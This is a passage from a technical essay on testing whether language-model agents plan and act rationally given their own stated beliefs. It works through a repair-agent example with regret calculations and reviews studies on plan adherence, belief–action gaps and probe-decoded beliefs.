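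The market's probability is also evidence, and a sensible forecaster might move their estimate towards it. That alone shouldn't change the side of the bet, because a model that starts at 0.6 and moves part of the way to 0.454 is still above the market. If it adopts the market's figure, both sides become equally good for a bettor with linear utility, and we can learn nothing from the direction of a compulsory bet. Pal and colleagues say they told the models the market was fair, but their printed prompts call it inefficient, which gave the models a reason not to defer to it.

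The same team ran another test without payoffs. They asked a model a question, told it its answer was wrong, and recorded whether it changed the answer. A user's objection may be a good reason to reconsider, so they didn't treat any particular rate of changing as correct. They only checked whether a model kept its answers more often when it was more confident in them, scoring perfect agreement as 1 and complete reversal as −1. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 across four sets of questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.84, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. The method of measuring confidence can reverse the result. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the team read its confidence from token probabilities, but 0.64 when they estimated it by sampling many answers.

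Calculating the repair agent's regret requires a known utility, so the tester must state the payoffs and risk the same problems as in the betting experiment. As a control similar to the coin toss, the tester can tell a copy of the agent that the probability of a configuration fault is exactly 0.7, give it the payoffs and see whether it runs the diagnostic. If it doesn't, the problem is how it handles the payoffs, and measuring its beliefs more accurately won't fix that.

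## Eliciting a plan and scoring it against stated beliefs

Whether the repair agent should run its diagnostic depends on how likely it thinks each fault is, how reliable it thinks the diagnostic is, whether it expects each repair to work, and what it would do after each result. A tester who wants to score the whole plan has to elicit all of these.

No published study seems to score a language model's whole conditional plan using the model's own probabilities. The search for one covered only recent preprints and could have missed it, but Smolin and Wilder also list work beyond one-off decisions as a topic for future research. The protocol below therefore combines methods that researchers have used separately.

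1. Fix the decision tree, which lists the possible faults, the actions open to the agent at each point, and the possible results of each observation.
2. Elicit the probability of each fault, of each diagnostic result given each fault, and of each repair working.
3. Elicit the plan as a table that gives a first action and then an action for every possible result.
4. State the payoffs, or at least put bounds on them.
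5. Compute the expected utility of every plan in the tree from the agent's own probabilities, and from these the regret of the elicited plan.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with reworded prompts and report the range of regrets.

### Setting up the test

A realistic task can have few enough distinct situations to list. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, studied simulated support conversations in which an agent helps a customer whose phone has lost service, mobile data or picture messaging. The agents wrote 18,254 different messages in 1,721 conversations. When Vatsa and Eiers kept only the facts that the next move depended on, such as whether the problem was fixed and which check came next, 69 different situations remained, and the last 179 conversations added none. A table of 69 rows is long but manageable. The tester still has to choose the right facts, since an agent that relies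 on a fact missing from the tree may look inconsistent when it isn't.

For the second step, the tester asks how likely the diagnostic is to name the configuration if the configuration is at fault, then asks the same about the database. *Value of Information* (2026) elicits similar numbers to work out which questions a model should ask a user. The model gives probabilities for the unknown facts about the user, then predicts the user's answer under each possibility. *Depth or Description?* (2026) tells a model to assume a particular cause and reads the probability of each result from the model's token probabilities instead of asking for a number. Those probabilities come from an ensemble of four models, so a tester using this method would need to apply it to the agent's own model.

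One question should cover both faults, so that the agent can make their probabilities add up to 1. The questions about faults, diagnostic results and repairs should each go to a separate copy of the agent's context window, so that an answer to one can't influence the others.

The table in the third step should include results that the agent doesn't expect. For the repair agent, it might read "First, run the diagnostic. If it names the configuration, repair the configuration. If it names the database, repair the database." Filling in every row may prompt the agent to consider a branch it would otherwise have ignored, making its plan look better than the one it would have used. The tester can check for this by asking another copy of the agent for a plan in ordinary prose.

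The agent needs to know the payoffs to plan, but learning them may change its beliefs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* compares the probability a model gives from the evidence alone with the one it gives alongside a decision. In six models with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, prompted for a direct answer, the payoffs shifted the probability by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation would explain. If the payoffs moved a repair agent's belief from 0.7 to 0.9, repairing at once would be right by the belief it planned with. A tester should therefore also ask for the probability in a copy of the planning context, and compute the regret under each answer.

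A quarter to a half of the same models' decisions contradicted the probability the model had just reported. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this share to 5–8% for three of the six models, so a tester should let the agent reason before it fills in the table.

Leaving out a payoff is risky because the agent may not point out that it is missing. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* withheld the cost of one or both kinds of error in half the cases, and the small models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of all cases. A repair agent that isn't told the price of the diagnostic might similarly assume one. Its plan would then be hard to interpret because, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out, different combinations of beliefs and losses can lead to the same choice.

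Sometimes the tester needs only bounds on the cost. At a belief of 0.7, skipping the diagnostic has a regret of 20 minus the cost. If the tester knows only that the agent puts the cost between 5 and 15, the regret is also between 5 and 15, so skipping is irrational for any cost in that range. If the cost could be as high as 25, the test is inconclusive.

### Scoring the repair agent

Let $p$ be the agent's probability of a configuration fault. Let $r_C$ and $r_D$ be the probabilities that the diagnostic correctly identifies a configuration fault and a database fault, and let $w_C$ and $w_D$ be the probabilities that the matching repair works. If repairing the wrong part never helps, then

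$$EU(\text{test and follow})=100\,[\,p\,r_C w_C+(1-p)\,r_D w_D\,]-10,$$
$$EU(\text{repair configuration at once})=100\,p\,w_C.$$

Suppose the agent reports $p = 0.7$, gives 0.9 for both reliabilities, and is certain that the right repair works. Repairing the configuration at once is then worth 70 and testing first is worth 80, so an agent that plans to repair at once has a regret of 10. At a stated belief of 0.79, the regret of that plan falls to 1. Above 0.8 it is zero, and testing first is the worse plan, with a regret of 5 at a belief of 0.85.

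The agent's other answers also affect the comparison. If the agent thinks the diagnostic is only 80% reliable, testing first is worth 70, and both plans are equally good at $p = 0.7$. If it thinks the right repair works only 90% of the time, testing first is worth 71 and repairing at once is worth 63, which lowers the regret from 10 to 8. At a stated belief of 0.79, this last change reverses the verdict, because repairing at once is then worth 71.1, slightly more than testing first.

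*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* describes each decision in eight equivalent ways, such as taking a precaution, buying insurance or placing a bet. It then recovers the decision threshold from every finished prompt to check that the rewording hasn't changed the problem. A tester could write rewordings in the same way, describing the cost of the diagnostic as a fee, a deduction of points or a smaller prize, and checking that the threshold is still 0.8.

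Suppose the repair agent always plans to repair at once, but states beliefs of 0.70, 0.72, 0.79 and 0.83 under four wordings. Its regrets are 10, 8, 1 and 0, so the tester should report a range of 0 to 10. The result is clearer if the wording changes the plan but not the belief. If the payoffs are the same, an agent that always states 0.7 can't be right both to test first under one wording and to repair at once under another.

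### Noisy answers

An agent's reports also vary when the wording stays the same. Suppose they are normally distributed around its belief with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the tester had no earlier view about that belief. If the agent reports 0.7 once and repairs immediately, there is about a 16% chance that its belief is above 0.8 and the plan is right. After a report of 0.79 the chance is about 46%, so the test is almost uninformative. After a report of 0.6 it is about 2%.

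Averaging five reports from copies of the same context lowers the standard deviation to about 0.045. The 16% chance falls to about 1%, but the 46% chance only falls to 41%. When a belief is this close to the threshold, changing the cost of the diagnostic makes more sense than collecting more reports. For instance, at a cost of 5, the threshold moves to 0.85, and an agent whose belief is 0.79 has a regret of 6 if it skips the diagnostic.

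Noise in the reports also makes rational agents look irrational on average. An agent that believes exactly 0.8 loses nothing by repairing at once. But half of its reports will fall below 0.8, and each of these produces a positive regret. The reports above 0.8 can't cancel these because regret is never negative. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average measured regret is about 4. The tester can reduce this bias by averaging the reports before computing the regret, but still needs to estimate how much bias remains.

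*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* estimates a similar bias in its measure of how far payoffs shift beliefs. It compares one report made alongside a decision with the average of five reports based on the evidence alone. If the single reports in the two settings have standard deviations $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_A$, then a model whose belief never shifts will still show an average difference of

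$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}.$$

With both standard deviations at 0.1, this comes to about 0.09, so a measured shift of 0.09 would not be evidence that the payoffs had changed the agent's belief.

### Dominated plans

Some verdicts don't depend on the exact belief. The table below shows the regret of all six plans in the repair example at two stated beliefs, and the range of regrets if the true belief is within 0.1 of the stated one. The diagnostic's reliability stays at 0.9 and its cost at 10.

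| Plan | Regret at 0.70 | Range for 0.60–0.80 | Regret at 0.79 | Range for 0.69–0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair configuration at once | 10 | 0–20 | 1 | 0–11 |
| Repair database at once | 50 | 40–60 | 59 | 49–78 |
| Test, then follow the result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–9 |
| Test, then repair configuration regardless | 20 | 10–30 | 11 | 10–21 |
| Test, then repair database regardless | 60 | 50–70 | 69 | 59–88 |
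| Test, then do the opposite of the result | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80–89 |

At a stated belief of 0.79, the tester can't tell whether the agent should test first or repair at once. But testing and then repairing the configuration regardless of the result has a regret of at least 10. Repairing the configuration at once dominates this plan, meaning it is better in every possible world, because it avoids the cost of a test whose result is never used. This holds even if the tester has mismeasured the agent's beliefs or doesn't know the exact cost of the diagnostic.

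Doing the opposite of the result isn't dominated in this strict sense, since it succeeds whenever the diagnostic is wrong. But if the agent thinks the diagnostic is right more than half the time, following the result is better on average, whichever fault is present. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on the agent's probability for each fault, and it would be the same even if the reported reliability of 0.9 were much too high.

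A tester who expects noisy answers could design tasks that include dominated plans, but checking only for those would be a mistake, because an agent could avoid every dominated plan and still choose badly. For example, no plan dominates repairing the database at once, but that plan has a regret of at least 40 at any belief between 0.6 and 0.8.

### The nearest published studies

Vatsa and Eiers come closest to this protocol in a second experiment, which uses a simulated coding task. The task has 46 situations the agent can reach, and each move takes some number of minutes. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a one-page description and asked it to estimate the probabilities of each move's outcomes. A standard algorithm then used those estimates to compute the table of moves that would take the least time on average. Following this table took an average of 29.94 minutes per task, the same as following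 a table computed from the true probabilities.

When Opus 5.5 chose a move for each situation itself, its choices took 32.96 minutes, about 10% longer. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, reasoned about what each move would reveal, and its choices took 32.21 minutes. The two models' choices matched the table from the true probabilities in only 54% and 59% of situations, so many of the disagreements must have added little time or been in situations that rarely came up.

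The same model produced the estimates and the quick choices, which suggests that its plan was worse than its own probabilities warranted. However, Vatsa and Eiers computed these times from the true probabilities, whereas a plan's regret is computed from the agent's own. Judged by the model's estimates, its choices can't beat the table computed from those estimates, but the experiment doesn't measure how far they fall short. The experiment also covers only one simulated world. Claude wrote that world, including its probabilities, so it may have found them unusually easy to estimate.

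Other studies share some of the protocol's steps. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) scores whole plans, such as routes and timetables for delivery vehicles, against a reference model that only the judge uses. An agent with a false belief would therefore score lower even if its plan followed from that belief. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) infers beliefs from a model's written reasoning over many rounds of an optimisation task and finds that they correlate well with the model's selections. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses an agent's estimated beliefs to compute regret for individual moves rather than whole plans. Neither of the last two studies elicits a conditional plan.

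### Following a plan from the prompt

Scoring a plan helps predict an agent's behaviour only if the agent follows the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of whether agents do this, looks at plans that agents receive in their instructions. It analyses 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects, using four models and eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan has four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and validate the fix.

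Liu and colleagues measured plan adherence with three scores. The first is the share of the plan's steps that the agent performs at least once. The second is the share that first appear in the right order. The third falls when the agent adds kinds of steps that aren't in the plan. The overall score is the cube root of their product. An agent that performs all four steps of a plan but writes the test before looking at the code scores 1, 0.75 and 1, for an overall score of 0.91. If it only finds the code and edits it, it scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.63 overall. Skipping a step lowers both of the first two scores, since a missing step can't appear in the right order.

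The table shows the average scores for bugs the agents fixed when the program repeated the standard plan every five steps.

| Model | Steps performed | Right order | No added kinds of steps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

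A high score doesn't show that the plan guided the agent. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the instructions, Devstral-small still went through most of the same steps, presumably because of its training. They also told agents to edit the code before writing the test. Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway, and its order score for fixed bugs was 0.75. Its near-perfect adherence to the standard plan may therefore be due largely to the plan matching its habits.

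The plan had some influence, because all four models fixed fewer bugs without it. Repeating the plan during the run improved success for all of them, which is consistent with an early instruction losing its effect as the context window fills up. But a plan with a missing step could be worse than no plan. Adherence was 13% lower on average when the team repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, although that comparison used only 31 tasks.

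An agent can have low adherence without having abandoned its plan. When the team added a final step asking for a summary of the changes, DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed commands in 413 tasks, and many of its runs ended early. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs, where the description was probably enough to find the fault. Later sections consider when new information justifies departing from a plan in this way.

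Most of these runs used SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs with automatic tests for judging the fix. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. These flaws are a bigger problem for the success rates than for the adherence scores, which depend on the agent's actions and not on whether its fix passed. They also weaken comparisons between successful and unsuccessful runs, such as the finding that adherence was significantly higher in successful runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 but not for the other two models.

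### Following a declared plan

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied plans that agents wrote themselves. They used three models and four sets of tasks: household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and SWE-bench Verified. The model first wrote a plan, then worked in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in its context window. A rule-based checker matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. A run passed only if the agent carried out every step the checker could score, in the declared order, though it could take other actions in between.

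| Task set | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Runs with longer plans passed less often. On ALFWorld, 37% to 50% of runs with four- or five-step plans passed, compared with 5% to 21% of runs with six- or seven-step plans. Some decline is inevitable when one missed step fails the whole run. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of completing each step in order, a four-step plan would pass 41% of the time and an eight-step plan 17%. Gemma's drop on ALFWorld, from 50% to 5%, is too steep for this effect alone to explain.

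The exact percentages are uncertain. On 100 of the ALFWorld runs, the checker's kappa scores for agreement with two human annotators were only 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35), so it may often be unclear whether an agent has followed its plan.

Neither study's measure would work for a conditional plan without changes. The repair agent's table contains two repairs, but a correct run includes only one, so a checker that expected every step would fail it. With Liu and colleagues' scores, if "run the diagnostic" and "make a repair" count as the steps, an agent that wrongly repairs the configuration after a database reading would score a perfect 1. A checker for a conditional plan has to find the table row that matches the result the agent received and compare the agent's next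 action with that row.

Oota and colleagues also wrote programs that enforce a plan's structure instead of relying on the model to follow it. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of ALFWorld tasks with a plan in its context window and 92% with the best of these programs. That program tries several plans and picks the most promising run, so extra attempts explain part of the gain. But it did better than picking from three independent runs of the ordinary loop.

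Vatsa and Eiers also found that enforcing a plan helped in their support conversations. The open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 31 of 114 tasks alone, 69 when its prompt included a checklist based on the computed plan, and 102 when a program carried out the plan and called the model only for the remaining turns. But the model solved 103 with the checklist when its reasoning mode was on, so enforcing a plan may be unnecessary for a model that reasons carefully about each step.

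### Adherence, plan quality and plan rationality

An agent can follow an irrational plan, or write a rational plan and then ignore it, so adherence and plan rationality need separate scores. Both differ from plan quality, which is how well an outside judge thinks the plan suits the task. In the table, the judge gives a probability of 0.7 to a configuration fault.

| Agent's belief | Declared plan | What the agent does | Follows its plan | Regret of the plan by the agent's belief | Loss by the judge's belief |
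|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Repair configuration at once | Repairs the configuration | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| 0.95 | Repair configuration at once | Repairs the configuration | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| 0.70 | Test, then follow the result | Gets a database reading, repairs the configuration | No | 0 | 0 |

The first two agents behave identically, but only the first has an irrational plan. The second needs better information, and the third has a good plan by any standard but fails to carry it out.

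A plan's judged quality may also be a poor guide to its success. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 in the ordinary loop, where it completed 48% of the tasks, and 2.53 in the program that tried several plans, where it completed about 91%. Across individual tasks, the correlation between rating and success was never above 0.181. Such ratings measure only how sensible a plan looks and don't depend on what the agent believes.

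To find the plan that guides the third agent's actions, a tester can stop the run just before the diagnostic gives its reading, copy the context window, and insert a configuration reading in some copies and a database reading in others. The tester can then record the agent's repairs in a second table and score it the same way as the declared one. If the agent repairs the configuration after both readings, the enacted plan has a regret of 20, compared with 0 for the declared plan. Waiting for database readings to occur on their own would take longer, since the agent expects them in only 34% of runs.

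## Comparing beliefs and actions at each step of a task

A tester can also check an agent without asking it for a plan. At each step of a task, the tester estimates what the agent believes and computes the regret of its action given that belief. This regret is called the belief–action gap.

Suppose the repair agent has no diagnostic. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to a configuration fault, then repairs the database. Given that belief, repairing the database has an expected value of 30 and repairing the configuration has an expected value of 70, so the gap is 40. If the agent had repaired the configuration, the gap would be zero, even though that repair has a 30% chance of failing.

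### Splitting expected regret

Someone who knew which part was broken would make the right repair and get 100. By that stricter standard, the agent's expected regret is 70 if it repairs the database and 30 if it repairs the configuration. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* splits this kind of expected regret into a part due to the agent's choice and a part due to its uncertainty.

Write $q(s)$ for the estimated belief in state $s$ and $v(s,a)$ for the value of action $a$ in that state. The expected regret of $a$ is

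$$\Delta(a)=\sum_s q(s)\max_{a'}v(s,a')-\sum_s q(s)\,v(s,a).$$

The first sum is what the agent would get on average if it learned the state before choosing, and the second is what it can expect from $a$. Let $B=\max_{a'}\sum_s q(s)\,v(s,a')$ be the value of the best single action under the belief. Adding and subtracting $B$ gives

$$\Delta(a)=\underbrace{B-\sum_s q(s)\,v(s,a)}_{\text{belief–action gap}}+\underbrace{\sum_s q(s)\max_{a'}v(s,a')-B}_{\text{value of perfect information}}.$$

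For the repair agent, $B$ is 70.

| Repair | Expected utility | Expected regret | Belief–action gap | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 30 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Configuration | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The value of perfect information is the same for both repairs, because it depends only on the belief and the payoffs. It is what a diagnostic that is never wrong would be worth to the agent, compared with 20 for the earlier diagnostic, which is sometimes wrong. An agent without a perfect diagnostic can't avoid this part of the regret, so only the gap counts against its rationality.

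### Inferring values from choices

These calculations need a value for every outcome. A tester can tell the repair agent what each repair is worth, but the belief–action study used inverse reinforcement learning to infer values from the model's own behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that maximises it, while the inverse method starts with behaviour and searches for values that would explain it.

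Early versions assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. The version in this study assumes only that the agent chooses better actions more often, as in the logit model described earlier. If $g(s_a)$ is the value of the state that move $a$ leads to, then

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{g(s_a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{g(s_{a'})}}.$$

For example, if four moves lead to states with values of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the agent should choose them about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7% of the time. The researchers started with the model's recorded moves and fitted the values that made those moves as likely as possible. Each state's value was a weighted sum of the model's average activations in that state, so they fitted the weights rather than a separate number for each state.

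As on any utility scale, the zero is arbitrary. The differences between values depend on how consistently the agent chooses. On this scale, a difference of 0.467 between two moves means the agent takes the better one about 1.6 times as often as the other.

### A grid with a key and a door

The study used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. The model had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal, moving one cell at a time. At each step, its input showed the whole grid and whether it was carrying the key, but none of its earlier moves. The researchers recorded 200 runs, totaling 3,194 steps.

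They estimated the model's belief with probes for its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They then multiplied the three sets of probabilities and ruled out impossible combinations to get a probability for each of the grid's 142 possible states. They did this with activations from the end of the prompt and again with activations from the end of the model's reasoning. To get an action that matched the earlier belief, they made the model choose a move without reasoning first.

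| Average over all steps | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy (spread) of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap fell by more than 40% after reasoning, while the decoded belief became less precise. On states held out from the probes' training, the position probe found the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, and was within one cell 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% after. The gap also fell on these states, from 0.316 to 0.199. So the model's moves fit the decoded belief better after reasoning, and this can't be because the belief became more precise.

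The vaguer belief is odd, because the model could still look up its position in the grid in its context window. For that reason, it may have stopped carrying its position in the activations that the probes read. In that case, the value of perfect information in the table reflects the probes more than the model's uncertainty. On 15 states where the researchers compared the two methods, the model always reported correctly which neighbouring cells were blocked, while the probes made mistakes.

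### When the choice settled

The researchers also tracked the model's preference as it reasoned. In 1,276 decisions from 95 runs, they cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points and made the model choose a move at each one. The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, at a median of 49% of the way through. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence in which the model committed to its move. The preference had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

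This complicates the earlier advice to copy an agent's context window just before it acts and ask the copy for a probability. The agent may have written several hundred tokens since its choice settled, so the copy's answer may reflect arguments that played no part in the choice. Asking at several points would help, but a tester can only identify the settling point afterwards, once it is clear that the choice didn't change again.

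If the model changes its preferred move because it corrects a belief, the two changes should occur together. For 46 decisions, the researchers asked the model six questions after each sentence of reasoning: whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The model's preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases (2.1%), and even fewer involved a correction. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

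But the six questions don't cover the beliefs most likely to change. When a model can see the whole grid, it reasons mostly to work out a route, and its belief about which route is shorter can change while its beliefs about the neighbouring walls stay the same. Similarly, asking a repair agent only about the log would miss changes in its estimate of the repair time.

The most direct evidence of a mismatch is three steps in which the model walked into a wall, even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the direction was blocked. Three cases can't show how common this is, and the separate question may have prompted the model to check something it had ignored when choosing a direction.

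### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

A model could write a plausible argument for a choice it made on other grounds, so an agent's written reasoning may not show what drives its actions. To test whether the reasoning affected the model's moves, the researchers took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the second decision, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from the first prompt. Adding just the first tenth of the reasoning was enough to shift the model toward the second move.

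A single sentence added by the researchers also had a large effect. In it, the model appeared to recheck the grid and conclude that its second choice was correct. When the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, the model switched every time. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's preference only 9.6% of the time.

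Edits to the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, from which they could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than adding a random pattern. Copying in the full activations from a different decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

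This is good evidence that the model's choices depended on its reasoning text. The comparison between text and activations is uneven, though, because new text affects every layer of the network from that point on, while the activation edits covered only 12 tokens and the model could still read the rest of the text. Also, the prediction at the chosen site was about how decided the model was, not which move it preferred. As the researchers say, the failed edits don't rule out that the information at that site has an effect.

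Changing the text doesn't show whether an action follows from a belief, either. Borrowed reasoning describes a different position in the grid, so it may change what the model believes as well as what it does. In the repair example, a tester could separate these effects by inserting an argument that the database is at fault, then asking one copy of the agent for its probability and letting another act. If the probability of a database fault rises and the agent repairs the database, its action still fits its belief. If it repairs the database while still giving a configuration fault a probability of 0.7, the gap is 40.

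### How far to trust the measured gap

The fitted values are the weakest part of the measurement. In states left out of the fitting, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A large gap may therefore mean that the model acted against its values, or that the fitted values were wrong. In a related experiment in a grid with four rooms, the same method predicted 96.0% of moves when fitted to the best moves, and 45.4% when fitted to the model's own. The activations contained enough information to rank the moves well, but the model's choices didn't follow such a ranking.

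Some of those choices may have come from habit, since the model already favoured moving right before any reasoning. Values attached to cells can't describe this preference well, because it is for a direction rather than any particular cell.

The researchers also fitted separate sets of values before and after reasoning, which makes the two gaps harder to compare. The gaps are on different scales, and a better fit tends to reduce the gap by itself. Measuring the gap as a share of expected regret avoids the difference in scale, and that share also fell, from 69% to 46%. But part of that fall comes from the rise in the value of perfect information, which may reflect the probes. Fitting also tends to make a consistent mistake look like a preference, which is a general problem in inferring values from behaviour.

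Computing regret one step at a time can also miss a bad plan. If the repair agent again has its diagnostic and plans to repair the configuration whatever the result, the tester will find a gap only if the diagnostic points to the database.

The values also need to include what can follow each step. Otherwise, the best plan will appear to begin with a mistake, because the diagnostic will look like a pure loss. Fitting the values to the agent's own behaviour may instead hide real mistakes. For example, an agent that always takes the same detour will seem to value the cells along it, so each step of the detour will look sensible.

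### Acting on a false map

In an earlier study of the same model, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) attributed more of the model's errors to its beliefs. They used 300 grids of different sizes, some open and some as dense as a maze. They trained a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid, including the walls and the goal, rather than decoding only its position. The probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but was less reliable about walls.

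They then compared each move with the shortest routes on the true grid and on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were correct according to the decoded map. These look like the errors of the mistaken agent in the first example, which acted sensibly on a false belief. The share of such errors was 88.4% in fairly open grids but only 37.4% in the densest mazes, where the model made most of its errors.

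The evidence for this reading is weaker than it looks from the average. If the model had been following the decoded map, its moves should have fitted that map better than they fitted the true grid. Overall they fitted it worse, at 82.5% against about 87% for the true grid. Some wrong moves would also match the map by luck. Where two of the four possible moves are equally good on the map, a random move matches it half the time.

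Arghal and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the true grid did. But each extra position can add moves that count as right, so the improvement was partly guaranteed.

They also looked for a plan in the activations by training a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. The decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model's reasoning, compared with 41.5% using activations from before it. The earlier activations worked better for runs of five or more moves, but the decoder still got all of the next five moves right only 7.3% of the time. That is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but too low for a tester to recover a whole plan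 from the activations.

A further experiment shows that it can be hard to tell a bad choice from an odd preference. The researchers put a useless key in a grid with no door. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. If we assume that its only objective was to reach the goal, these moves were mistakes. Using inverse reinforcement learning, we could instead infer that the model valued the key, and find little or no gap.

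### Knowing the rule and not following it

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) didn't need a probe because the model, Gemma 2 27B, wrote down its calculations. The model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could from a set of buttons with unknown average payouts. The researchers instructed it to use a standard algorithm that scores each button by its average payout so far, plus a bonus that shrinks with each press of that button. An unpressed button has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button before repeating any.

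The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it ranked the right button first. The published figures for individual outcomes imply that this happened in about 90% of steps, although the rate stated in the text is 87%. After a correct calculation, the model pressed that button only 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Because untried buttons have infinite scores, this second kind of choice counts as an error only while some button remains untried. The model's main failure was therefore that it didn't explore enough, much like a repair agent that skips the diagnostic and repairs at once because the diagnostic has no immediate payoff. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm.

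The errors don't necessarily lead to higher regret. With 20 buttons, the larger Gemma models did better over 50 presses than the algorithm, which spends much of such a short run exploring. So a model could reasonably doubt that the rule was the best way to earn rewards. But the experiment does show that the model often failed to follow a rule it had been told to use and had just worked through correctly, which is closer to a failure of plan adherence. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so newer models may be better at following such a rule.

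### Where the three studies agree and differ

In all of these studies, agents sometimes had the information they needed and still acted badly. Even in Arghal and colleagues' experiment, about 42% of the wrong moves were also wrong on the decoded map. In both grid studies, the model's position became harder to decode after reasoning, and small edits to the activations rarely controlled its moves. But these two studies share four researchers and a model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

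The studies disagree about how often false beliefs explain wrong actions, partly because their methods hold different things fixed. Arghal and colleagues assumed that the model wanted the shortest route and let its map vary, so a false map could explain a wrong move. Schmied and colleagues fixed the rule and could see that the calculation was correct, so only the choice could be at fault. The belief–action study estimated both beliefs and values, so an error in either estimate could appear as a gap between beliefs and actions.

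One result in that study suggests that false beliefs don't fully explain the gap. In the 2,465 steps where every probe identified the true state both before and after reasoning, the gap after reasoning was 0.288, slightly larger than the overall average. Nearly all of these steps must have come from states in the probes' training data, so the correct readings are weaker evidence of the model's beliefs than they seem.

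None of the experiments closely resembles the repair problem. In both grid studies the model could see the whole grid, whereas the repair agent can't see which part has failed. Arghal and colleagues tried hiding parts of the grid, but gpt-oss-20b and the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking kept retracing their steps and heading for known dead ends, so the team left that version for later work. Someone testing the repair agent can avoid fitted values and probes by stating the payoffs and having the agent write down its probability before it acts. The result would then apply to an agent that has just written down a probability, which may choose more sensibly than one that hasn't.

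## Revising a plan when new information arrives

Suppose the repair agent gives a configuration fault a probability of 0.7, then runs its diagnostic and gets a database reading. It must now update that probability and decide whether the change calls for a different repair. An agent can get either step wrong, so a tester needs to check separately whether it updated its belief correctly given the evidence and whether it revised its plan appropriately given the new belief.

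The standard rule for changing a belief is conditionalisation, which means applying Bayes' rule to the new evidence. If the evidence is $e$, the new probability of a state $s$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(s)=P(s\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid s)\,P(s)}{P(e)}.$$

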